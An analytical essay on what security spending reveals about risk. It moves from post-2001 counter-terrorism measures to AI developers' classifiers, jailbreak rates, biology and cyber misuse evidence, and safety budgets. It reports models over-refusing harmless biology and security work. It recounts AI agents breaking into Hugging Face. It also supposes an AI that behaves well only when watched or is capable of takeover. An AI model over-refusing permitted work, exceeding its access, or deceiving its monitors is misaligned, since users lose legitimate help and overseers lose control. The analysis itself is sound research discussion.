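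The timing of plots also suggests that the new measures weren't holding back many attackers. If they had been, there should have been a wave of plots in the months after September 2001, before the measures were working, but there were few. This doesn't rule out an effect from police and passengers being more alert, which began immediately and cost much less.

Insurance prices are a limited guide to the threat of terrorism. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on it below one in 30,000. But insurers were pricing the risk that remained after security spending, and the government had agreed to cover part of their losses.

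Even a real danger of catastrophe might not justify the homeland security budget. Mueller and Stewart argue that someone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, whereas most of that budget went on guarding against much smaller attacks. They are more favourable to the FBI, which spent about $3 billion a year on counter-terrorism. Assuming the FBI removed 90 per cent of the risk, that spending would be justified if one attack on the scale of September 2001 would otherwise occur every 60 years. They accept that some people might find that rate plausible.

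### Harm that moves elsewhere

The formula's reduction in risk should cover all attacks, including any that terrorists move to a less protected target. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied this using quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They used a statistical model to relate the number of each kind of attack to recent numbers of the other kinds, then tested whether the pattern changed after each of six government policies was introduced. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased.

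The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an account of Enders's work, says that the shift was one for one, so metal detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of incidents. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* also found that new hijacking attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made arrest more certain. But American detectors may not explain the whole decline, since hijackings outside the United States also fell, from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in the following years, according to Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*.

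The detectors could still have reduced harm even if another attack replaced every hijacking they prevented. Suppose they prevent 20 hijackings that would each have caused $10 million of harm, and terrorists instead carry out 20 kidnappings that each cause $4 million. The benefit is $120 million. Counting only the hijackings would give $200 million, while counting incidents without considering their harm would give zero. Similarly, if half the harm prevented by the post-2001 measures had reappeared elsewhere, their reduction in risk would fall from 45 per cent to 22.5 per cent, and the break-even number would double to about 3,333 attacks a year.

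Countermeasures can also shift harm to people whom no terrorist has attacked. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, examined whether new airport security discouraged people from flying. They used a ten per cent sample of American domestic airline tickets from 1999 to 2003. Airports began screening checked bags at different times in 2002, so the economists could compare, for example, New York's Kennedy airport, which started in the last quarter of that year, with Atlanta, which did not. If passenger numbers fell at Kennedy relative to Atlanta, screening was a likely cause.

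Something else might have happened at Kennedy that quarter, so the analysis also covered passengers who were only changing planes there. They took the same flights but did not have their bags screened at Kennedy, and their numbers did not fall. The number of passengers starting their journeys fell by about 6 per cent across all airports, by 9 per cent at the fifty busiest, and by about 16 per cent on trips of under 500 miles from those fifty. Replacing private passenger screeners with federal ones had almost no effect, which suggests that the extra time and effort of having bags screened caused the decline.

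The larger fall on short trips suggests that many of these people drove instead, which is much more dangerous than flying. Blalock and colleagues roughly estimate that this led to more than 100 road deaths. They also estimate that airlines lost $1.1 billion in revenue, but this figure doesn't subtract the money that passengers who stayed at home saved on tickets. Some of the loss was avoidable, since seven airports screened bags by machine out of sight after check-in, which took none of the passengers' time.

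The road deaths alone outnumber the 19 people whom Islamist terrorists killed in the United States over twelve years. Baggage screening may still have prevented more deaths than it caused. The suitcase bomb that destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988 killed 187 Americans, so preventing one such attack would outweigh 100 road deaths. But neither a count of terrorism's victims nor the budget for baggage screening would include the people who died in their cars.

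## AI misuse and the cost of safeguards

Airport screening burdened passengers who threatened nobody, and AI developers' safeguards do the same to ordinary customers. A developer that wants to stop people from using its model to make a weapon or break into a network has to check huge numbers of harmless requests, turn some of them away, and withhold some abilities from people who would pay for them. Some developers also give other organisations money and tools to defend themselves. Biology and cybersecurity offer some direct evidence of the harm that misuse does, which can help show whether the scale of this effort reflects that harm.

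### What developers and their customers give up

The best-documented cost is computing. Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced the method in February 2025, mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards for many different harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but it also raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and made Claude refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

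Specialists get more of those refusals than other people do. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a false-positive rate of 1.5 per cent on an easier set of chemistry questions and 26 per cent on a PhD-level set. A working chemist could have legitimate questions refused every day, even if most customers never noticed the classifier.

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. A blocked query goes to a less capable model, which by August was Opus 5, so the customer loses only the difference in value between the two answers. If Fable 5's answer is worth £10 to a student and Opus 5's is worth £9, the safeguard costs the student £1. For someone designing a drug, that difference may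 be the only reason to pay for Fable 5.

Security workers had a similar problem. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company acknowledged that many of the blocked actions are part of routine professional security testing.

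Customers can't report a loss if they don't know about the restrictions causing it. Fable 5 also had restrictions on work to develop advanced AI models that users couldn't see. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. Outside testers can't easily measure the loss either. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score obtained without the classifiers is for a model the public can't use, and that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

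OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave up time and sales to put safeguards on its Astra model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, and warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security. Preventing misuse was only part of the reason for these measures, because OpenAI also designed some of the checks to stop the model from acting without permission.

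Developers also fund other people's defences. In April 2026 Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to Project Glasswing, which lets organisations that maintain important software use a powerful model to find flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million fund for open-source software in August. OpenAI had earlier committed $10 million in credits, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which OpenAI hopes defenders will use within six months.

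Most of this is gross diversion. Suppose credits with a list price of $1 billion cost $400 million in electricity and machine time. The developer gives up $400 million if the computers would otherwise have been idle, but closer to $1 billion if paying customers were waiting for them. The hundredfold increase between OpenAI's two commitments is also not evidence that the threat grew a hundredfold, since a company can quickly decide to be more generous or to look for more customers.

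### Why classifiers became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut the computing needed for its safeguards by about 96 per cent in less than a year. The engineers first replaced separate checks on the request and the answer with one classifier that checks both together, which took 50 per cent more computing. They then put a small classifier in front of the large one, so that only about a tenth of traffic needed the large one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while it writes.

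| System | Extra computing | Serious weaknesses that testers found | Testers' attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 23.7% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for both sides | about 36% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | about 6.6% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | about 1% | 1 | 198,000 |

(The middle two percentages come from multiplying 23.7 by 1.5 and then dividing by 5.4, the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.)

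The large fall in Anthropic's computing bill does not mean that the threat of misuse nearly disappeared. The city in the earlier example also spent much less on excellent guns than on ordinary ones, although it faced the same danger. Part of Anthropic's saving had nothing to do with misuse, since a newer version of the large classifier alone cut the cost to a third.

A classifier's percentage overhead can also fall because the model it protects takes more compute to run. A classifier that uses 1 unit of compute adds 20 per cent to a model that uses 5 units, but only 4 per cent to a model that uses 25. This probably explains little of the fall here, because Cunningham and colleagues report a more than fortyfold reduction in compute from the single classifier to the final system, and a fortyfold reduction alone would bring 36 per cent down to just under 1 per cent.

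Anthropic might instead have saved money by accepting weaker protection. That is unlikely, because testers found about 19 serious weaknesses per million attempts in the first system and 5 per million in the last. But the second rate is based on just one weakness found in 198,000 attempts. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have expected to find 3.7 weaknesses in that many attempts, and would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The last system is probably no weaker than the first, but how much stronger it is remains uncertain.

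The share of harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers refused also fell, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, retrained it, and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology queries went to the weaker model. Anthropic was no less worried about biological weapons. In the same announcement it said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could find nowhere else, and it kept blocking queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

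Models can also impose very different burdens when they face the same danger. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test of Claude models on a defensive task, screening biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Refused to assess toxins | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, and the difference between them on toxins is small enough to be due to chance. A laboratory screening the same sequences would see many refusals with Sonnet 5 and none with Haiku 4.5.

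### Misusers' effort

The effort misusers need to get round a safeguard is better evidence of whether it works than what the developer spends on it, because a safeguard that did nothing wouldn't slow them down. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to get round the protections against biological misuse on one model as on another released six months earlier. That is good evidence that the newer safeguards hinder misuse, at least in that field. It doesn't show how much harm they prevent, because a safeguard can be equally hard to get round whether the misuse it blocks would do great harm or very little.

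Expert testers also differ from most misusers. Suppose that of 1,000 people who want to misuse a model, 900 would give up after an hour, 90 after five hours, and 10 would keep trying for months. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to defeat stops none of them, while one that takes seven hours stops 990. But if the remaining ten include everyone with the skill to make a weapon, even the seven-hour safeguard would not prevent most of the worst harm.

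Not every misuser has to put in those hours, because once one person finds and shares a way past the safeguards, others can copy it until the developer fixes the weakness. OpenAI retests Astra against the jailbreaks its testers found earlier, which should make attackers start again more often. Misusers can also switch to another model, as terrorists switched from hijacking to kidnapping. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* notes that protection still varies between companies and that every system tested can still be bypassed in some way.

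Some of the burdens on a misuser recur with every use, such as less accurate answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on PhD-level science questions, it got 74 per cent right, but its score fell to 49 and 32 per cent under two methods of evading the classifiers. Guessing would get about 25 per cent, so the lower score is barely better than chance. A novice probably couldn't spot the wrong answers, though an expert might. Anthropic worries that attackers will find methods that do less damage to the answers, and the gap between the two methods' scores suggests that they could.

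### Biology: precaution and a trial

Anthropic was already using classifiers to guard against biological and chemical weapons when researchers ran the largest public test of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

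The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Only four people in the AI group and five in the other group did. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
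| Core tasks, result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, so the classifiers can't explain this result. For these tasks and these people, the trial came close to measuring what AI adds when nothing blocks it. Observers can usually only guess at this part of undefended harm.

The forecasters were much too optimistic about what novices could do with AI. At the 27 per cent success rate they predicted, about 21 of the 77 people in the AI group would have finished. But the trial doesn't rule out their forecast that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people finished in either group that a trial like this would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 per cent of the time.

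Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

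Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a larger effect from the UK institute's studies, in which AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The two findings are compatible, because Hong's participants also got further through the early stages with AI but then mostly failed at the lab work.

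The precaution may still be justified. The worst misusers may be trained scientists or state weapons programmes rather than undergraduates, and the trial did not test whether AI helps them. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might or might not help. A safeguard against a rare disaster can be worthwhile even if it changes the odds by far less than a trial of 153 people could detect, as with the nuclear bomb in the counter-terrorism example. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

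The trial also did not test newer models. Participants began with the models available in June 2025, and the last one added, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived four days before the end. Anthropic says that Fable 5, which came out ten months after the trial finished, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. That is the developer's own assessment, and strong answers on a screen did not lead to finished viruses in 2025. The only way to find out whether they do now is to repeat the trial with the newer models.

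The precaution may therefore have been wise even if those who took it overestimated what novices could do with mid-2025 models. Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology queries in June 2026 is good evidence of what the company feared, but the trial is much better evidence of what AI added to novices' skills the year before.

### Cyber: tests, attacks and patches

In cybersecurity, the evidence from tests of what models can do is much clearer than the evidence from attacks of what misusers have done. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed, for the first time, a task that calls for up to ten years of experience. By spring 2026, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated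 multi-step attacks from start to finish. AISI also found that the length of task models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend.

OpenAI's tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The model scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so staff assembled 20 more recent flaws. While working on those, Astra found and used two others that nobody had known about.

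These results measure ability in controlled conditions, and the UK government warns that they do not assess real-world risk. An ability adds harm only if someone wants to use it, can get access to it, and couldn't have done the same damage with older tools.

The attacks mentioned in developers' announcements are poor evidence of how often people misuse AI. OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in help after attacks on American water systems, but it doesn't attribute those attacks to AI. Anthropic describes a $1.5 million theft that its model helped a bank stop. The criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls, both of which criminals could do long before these models existed. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents did break into another organisation's systems, but that was a failure to control AI rather than misuse by a person.

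Misuse could still be common. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and a developer sees only what people do with its own models. But the case for large defensive spending currently depends more on the tests than on recorded damage.

Defenders' workloads have grown. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, or about 200 each. It also reports that about 150 more organisations were joining. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expects its own releases to keep growing.

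The immediate cause of all these patches was that defenders had a better way to find flaws, most of which must have been in the software already. An observer could easily mistake the patches for a response to a wave of attacks. AI has made finding flaws cheaper, and people may buy more protection when it gets cheaper, as in Courant and Porter's soap example. Companies would probably be finding and fixing more flaws even if no criminal had ever used AI.

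Some of the spending on fixing flaws is still a cost of AI misuse, because companies are hurrying to fix them before attackers with similar models find them. But patches also keep out attackers who don't use AI, so counting all of the spending as a cost of AI misuse would overstate that cost.

### Forecasts from people who sell security

Security vendors' forecasts of global spending on their products are weak evidence of harm, because spending can also rise with new regulations, higher prices or good salesmanship. Vendors can relabel old products as defences against AI. Forecasts can also be partly self-fulfilling, if companies read them and raise their budgets to keep up with everyone else.

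Vendors also gain when customers are worried. OpenAI predicted when it announced its $1 billion programme that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and it urged organisations to act now. Two days earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI was courting customers for defensive cybersecurity and saw these sales as a critical source of revenue. The prediction may well be right, and the UK institute's results give it some support, but OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to make it either way.

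Suppose vendors predict rapid growth in 95 per cent of cases where the threat is severe and 90 per cent of cases where it is mild. An observer who put the probability of a severe threat at 50 per cent would raise it only to 51 per cent after reading such a forecast. A forecast of shrinking sales would be more informative. It would appear in 5 per cent of severe cases and 10 per cent of mild ones, so it would lower the observer's estimate from 50 to 33 per cent.

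For the same reason, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are better evidence of its beliefs than its $1 billion commitment. The subsidised access may win customers, while the restrictions stop OpenAI from selling to people who would buy the product. The restrictions are still imperfect evidence, because calling a model too dangerous for general use also advertises it, and a company that expects blame for an attack has its own reasons to be careful. OpenAI probably does believe that Astra could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and its tests give it good grounds, but neither the tests nor the restrictions show how many people would try to use Astra that way.

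## AI safety budgets as evidence of risk

People have already misused AI in some attacks, which researchers can study. But the disaster that many AI safety researchers fear most, in which AI systems escape human control and kill people on a vast scale, has never happened, so nobody can measure the damage. People sometimes use safety budgets as a substitute, taking large ones as a sign that insiders see danger or small ones as a sign that they don't.

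### Who spends what

The most detailed figures are for philanthropic spending. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who give or seek grants, covers the main donors, though many of its numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Public grants only, for 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly other donors' money |
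| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly reducing existential risk from AI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Mostly academic research |

Smaller funds bring the total to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Three funders account for more than 90% of the increase, and two of their 2026 figures are extrapolations. For example, Longview's published total rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the *Bulletin* doubles that to estimate the full year.

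Some of the money also appears twice, because Coefficient Giving supports other organisations on the list. Adding the amounts that recipients report would cause more double counting. For example, the research group FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025 from funders that include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Definitions also vary. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts SFF's grants for AI at $34 million, but it classifies organisations based on their websites, and a group that works on AI doesn't necessarily work on safety.

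Government figures are scattered. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) describes a Canadian contribution of $1 million to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund supports research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year, so the money would last about 18 months at the maximum rate. The economist Chevalier (2025) reports in *Existential AI risk* that the US Congress and President maintained spending on asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

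AI developers have the largest budgets but publish the least useful figures on safety spending. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* divides AI companies' costs into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before a planned public share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from it that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. That figure must include safety research, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

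*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which uses data up to 2024, estimates developers' safety spending from headcount. Its author guessed the size of the safety teams at four companies, multiplied by typical salaries, and doubled the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. The resulting estimate of about $32 million a year probably leaves out a lot of computing costs, as the author acknowledges.

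Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the flight carries 300 people, they would cost $180 million a year at $600,000 each, the figure that *An Overview* uses for Anthropic's staff. Anthropic alone spends at least that much every six days on training, research and internal computing.

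Another measure is safety's share of companies' published research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* calculates this share but describes its link to what companies really devote to safety as dubious. A company that publishes its safety work and keeps its other research secret would look far more cautious than it is.

### Two opposite readings

Large safety budgets have several causes besides danger. A company may want a good reputation, or expect regulators to demand the work anyway. Safety research also improves products. *An Overview* counts reinforcement learning from human feedback among OpenAI's contributions to safety, but this method, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, also makes chatbots more pleasant to use. Only part of a safety budget therefore reflects the danger.

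Safety budgets also depend on donors' wealth. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it can afford to give more when the company becomes more valuable, whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

Safety budgets can also be small because a developer that moves researchers to safety may fall behind its competitors, and because governments tend to repeat last year's budget with small changes. The likelihood ratio shows how much these causes weaken each reading. In the invented figures below, an observer initially thinks severe and mild danger are equally likely.

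| Influences on budgets | Developers that spend heavily if danger is severe | Developers that spend heavily if danger is mild | Probability of severe danger after a large budget | Probability of severe danger after a small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and habit | 30% | 15% | 67% | 45% |
| Competition, habit, reputation, regulation and product quality | 45% | 35% | 56% | 46% |

A small budget hardly changes the observer's mind in either row, because most developers would have one whatever the danger. A large budget is useful evidence in the top row, where few developers would have one without a good reason, but much weaker evidence in the bottom row, where developers have other reasons to spend. Nobody knows these percentages for real companies, so anyone who draws a confident conclusion from a safety budget is assuming values for them.

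### The comparison with military spending

In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee tells American policymakers that they spend about $800 billion a year on the military and $0.1 billion on AI alignment. Lee argues that if they spend 8,000 times less on AI, they must believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller. Lee doesn't conclude from the small budget that the danger itself is small.

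The argument assumes that a given percentage increase in spending would reduce either risk by a similar percentage. Suppose 10 per cent more spending cuts each risk by 1 per cent. The increase would cost $80 billion for the military and $10 million for AI safety. If the two risks were equally bad, the $10 million would buy as much protection as the $80 billion, and the government should move some money from the military to AI safety. The present split makes sense only if the AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than the military one.

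Lee treats military risk as equivalent to at most an 8 per cent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing that by 8,000 gives 0.001 per cent for AI. But in the surveys Lee cites, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 2.1 per cent, and the median AI expert 5 to 12 per cent. A policymaker who thinks there is even a 0.05 per cent chance of coming to agree with the superforecasters can't consistently put the risk at 0.001 per cent, because 0.05 per cent of 2.1 per cent is already slightly more than that.

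One commenter objected that money for AI safety would be useless because nobody knows how to buy it. Lee replied that an army facing drone swarms it couldn't stop would still pay for research. If there is an even chance that spending works as well on AI as on the military, the expected benefit is at least half as large, so the 8,000 falls only to 4,000. That is a good answer to people who are unsure whether spending would help, but someone with strong reasons to think it would achieve almost nothing could still believe that the risk is severe and the budget should be small, as in the case of the city with feeble guns.

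The equal-percentage assumption also matters more than it seems to. In the economic model, with k at 0.05, a city facing harm of 21 spends about 1 and a city facing harm of 200 spends 46. Both cities are behaving sensibly, yet spending differs 47-fold while harm differs less than tenfold. The ratio of two budgets therefore isn't the ratio of two risks, although an 8,000-fold gap is still very hard to explain this way.

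The $0.1 billion figure is also a problem because it comes from an estimate of safety funding worldwide, much of it from donors. Lee puts the US AI Safety Institute's budget at $10 million, which would make the government's gap 80,000-fold. Using the $1.8 billion that donors may give in 2026 would shrink the gap to about 440-fold, even if no official's view of the risk had changed.

Lee blames the gap on budgets that stayed "within the status quo" while fear of invasion fell and concern about AI rose. Habit is a plausible reason for military budgets to stay large, but it explains less about AI, since the cuts Chevalier reports were a change of policy. Another commenter pointed out that military spending rewards politicians' constituents, so a budget can survive even if no one believes it matches the risk. If either Lee or this commenter is right, an observer can infer very little from the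 small AI budget about what officials believe.

### When other people bear the harm

Like the city that bore only a twentieth of the harm, a developer may spend little on safety because most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people. Let s be the share of the harm that falls on the developer. It then chooses d to minimise its own loss:

developer's loss = d + sH·exp(−kd)

The solution is the earlier formula with sH in place of H:

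d = ln(ksH)/k

With undefended harm of 1,000 and k at 0.05, the results are:

| Developer's share of the harm | Spending | Residual damage | Total loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.2 | 20 | 98.2 |
| 50% | 64.4 | 40 | 104.4 |
| 10% | 32.2 | 200 | 232.2 |
| 2% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

It would be best for society if the developer spent 78.2. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm spends only 32.2, which leaves ten times as much damage as spending 78.2 would. The earlier city also spent 32.2, against a threat of 100, so an observer who forgot that most of the harm falls on others would infer a threat of 100 here too, a tenth of the actual one. A developer that bears 2 per cent or less of the harm spends nothing, just as it would if there were no danger.

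Developers also have an unusually attractive alternative to spending on safety, which is making their models more powerful. On one account of their budgets, companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it brings the same commercial benefit as a dollar spent on more powerful models. The benefit of safety work includes a better brand and fewer lawsuits. Suppose a dollar spent on more powerful models returns three. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm will then spend only 10.2 on safety, because beyond that point another dollar would save it less than three, and residual damage rises to 600. A boom in AI could therefore shrink safety budgets even if no one became less worried about the risk.

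Outside funding may then replace the developer's own spending. If donors pay for 20 of work the developer would otherwise have bought, the developer needs to spend only another 12.2 to reach its preferred total of 32.2, and society is no safer. Total spending would rise only if donors spent more than 32.2. Where this replacement happens, adding philanthropic budgets to company budgets would show who is paying but not how much extra safety the donors have bought.

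This argument is strong for work that a company would pay for anyway, such as stopping a model from deleting a customer's files, but much weaker for research with no commercial use in the next few years. It also assumes that companies care only about profit. Some managers may want to prevent a catastrophe for its own sake, which in the model has the same effect as the company bearing a larger share of the harm, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much larger.

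Competition makes it even harder to infer the level of risk from a company's safety measures. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but won't slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does too. A company could take that position whether it thought the danger slight or terrible, since it would lose customers by slowing down alone and might only hand the lead to a less careful rival.

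### Safety effort as a thermostat

The same account also says that company safety budgets rise and fall over time, like heating controlled by a thermostat. Warning signs, such as an AI system breaking into a network, make companies and governments more aware of the risk. They put more effort into safety, so there are fewer warning signs. People then relax, and effort falls until problems reappear.

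Events in the summer of 2026 fit the first half of the cycle. A report by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 7 July 2026). The institute gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and it failed three other companies. Later in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, and by late August both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their training.

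The sequence fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Almost any account of company behaviour would predict more caution after a serious breach. The theory's distinctive prediction is that effort will fall again if a long quiet period follows, but not enough time has passed to test this.

If the theory is right, budgets follow the dangers people can see. An AI system that behaved well because it knew it was being watched would produce no warning signs, and safety spending would fall when it ought to rise. This feedback would also fail completely if AI became capable of taking over, because a catastrophe might then be the first visible sign that safety was inadequate.

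The theory implies that donors who pay for work that prevents small incidents may achieve nothing in the long run, because companies and governments may respond by doing less themselves. In some versions of the argument, such work is even harmful if a larger scare would have led to a treaty. That depends on governments responding well to the scare, and the American response to the September 2001 attacks shows that a larger scare doesn't reliably produce better policy.

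### What society should spend and what it does spend

Economists can avoid having to interpret budgets by asking how large a budget should be. Charles Jones did this for AI in a 2025 working paper, *How much should we spend to reduce existential AI Risk?* As Chevalier describes it, Jones combined experts' forecasts of extinction with the value of a statistical life, the amount that American regulators are willing to spend to prevent one expected death. He also compared the result with spending on COVID-19. He concluded that society should spend a substantial fraction of national income on reducing the risk.

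The answer is so large because avoiding even a small chance of everyone dying is worth a lot. At $7.5 million a life, the benchmark Chevalier takes from Jones, eliminating a 1 per cent risk of extinction would be worth $75,000 to each person. Reducing the risk only to 0.9 per cent would be worth $7,500. Any such calculation therefore needs an estimate of how well safety spending works, which commenters on Lee's letter thought nobody had.

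Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in AI safety, but doubts that it will. She tests this by looking at asteroids, which could also destroy civilisation, and no country can protect only its own citizens from them. She puts the annual risk of an impact that would destroy all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that American efforts have halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which for 340 million Americans means about 4,100 expected lives saved. These efforts cost about $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's benchmark.

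Her figure for the implied value of a life is probably a little low. About 40 per cent of the risk she counts comes from asteroids large enough to destroy a city, and she treats a hit by one of these as if it would kill every American. Leaving them out raises the figure to about $1.2 million, still only a sixth of the benchmark. But she also counts only ten years of a benefit she describes as permanent, and counting more years would lower the figure again.

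Asteroids are a good test of whether small budgets mean little danger, because astronomers can estimate the risk without using NASA's budget. Someone who inferred the risk from that budget, assuming that Americans value a life at $7.5 million, would get a figure about a tenth as large as the one Chevalier uses. In a 2023 survey 60 per cent of Americans thought that asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 per cent thought that the agency shouldn't do it, so public indifference doesn't explain the gap.

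Chevalier suggests that people may value the survival of humanity at less than the sum of individual lives, or may struggle to judge very unlikely events. Countries can also leave the work to others, and hardly any outside the United States and Europe spend meaningful amounts. She expects these problems to be harder with AI, because experts disagree about the probability of disaster and because a country that slows its own AI development gives up income that a rival might take. Jones's calculation of what society should spend could therefore be correct even if actual spending never came close to it.

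### The pauses of 2026

Some of the companies' reactions to the Hugging Face breach took more time and staff than an announcement would. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers.

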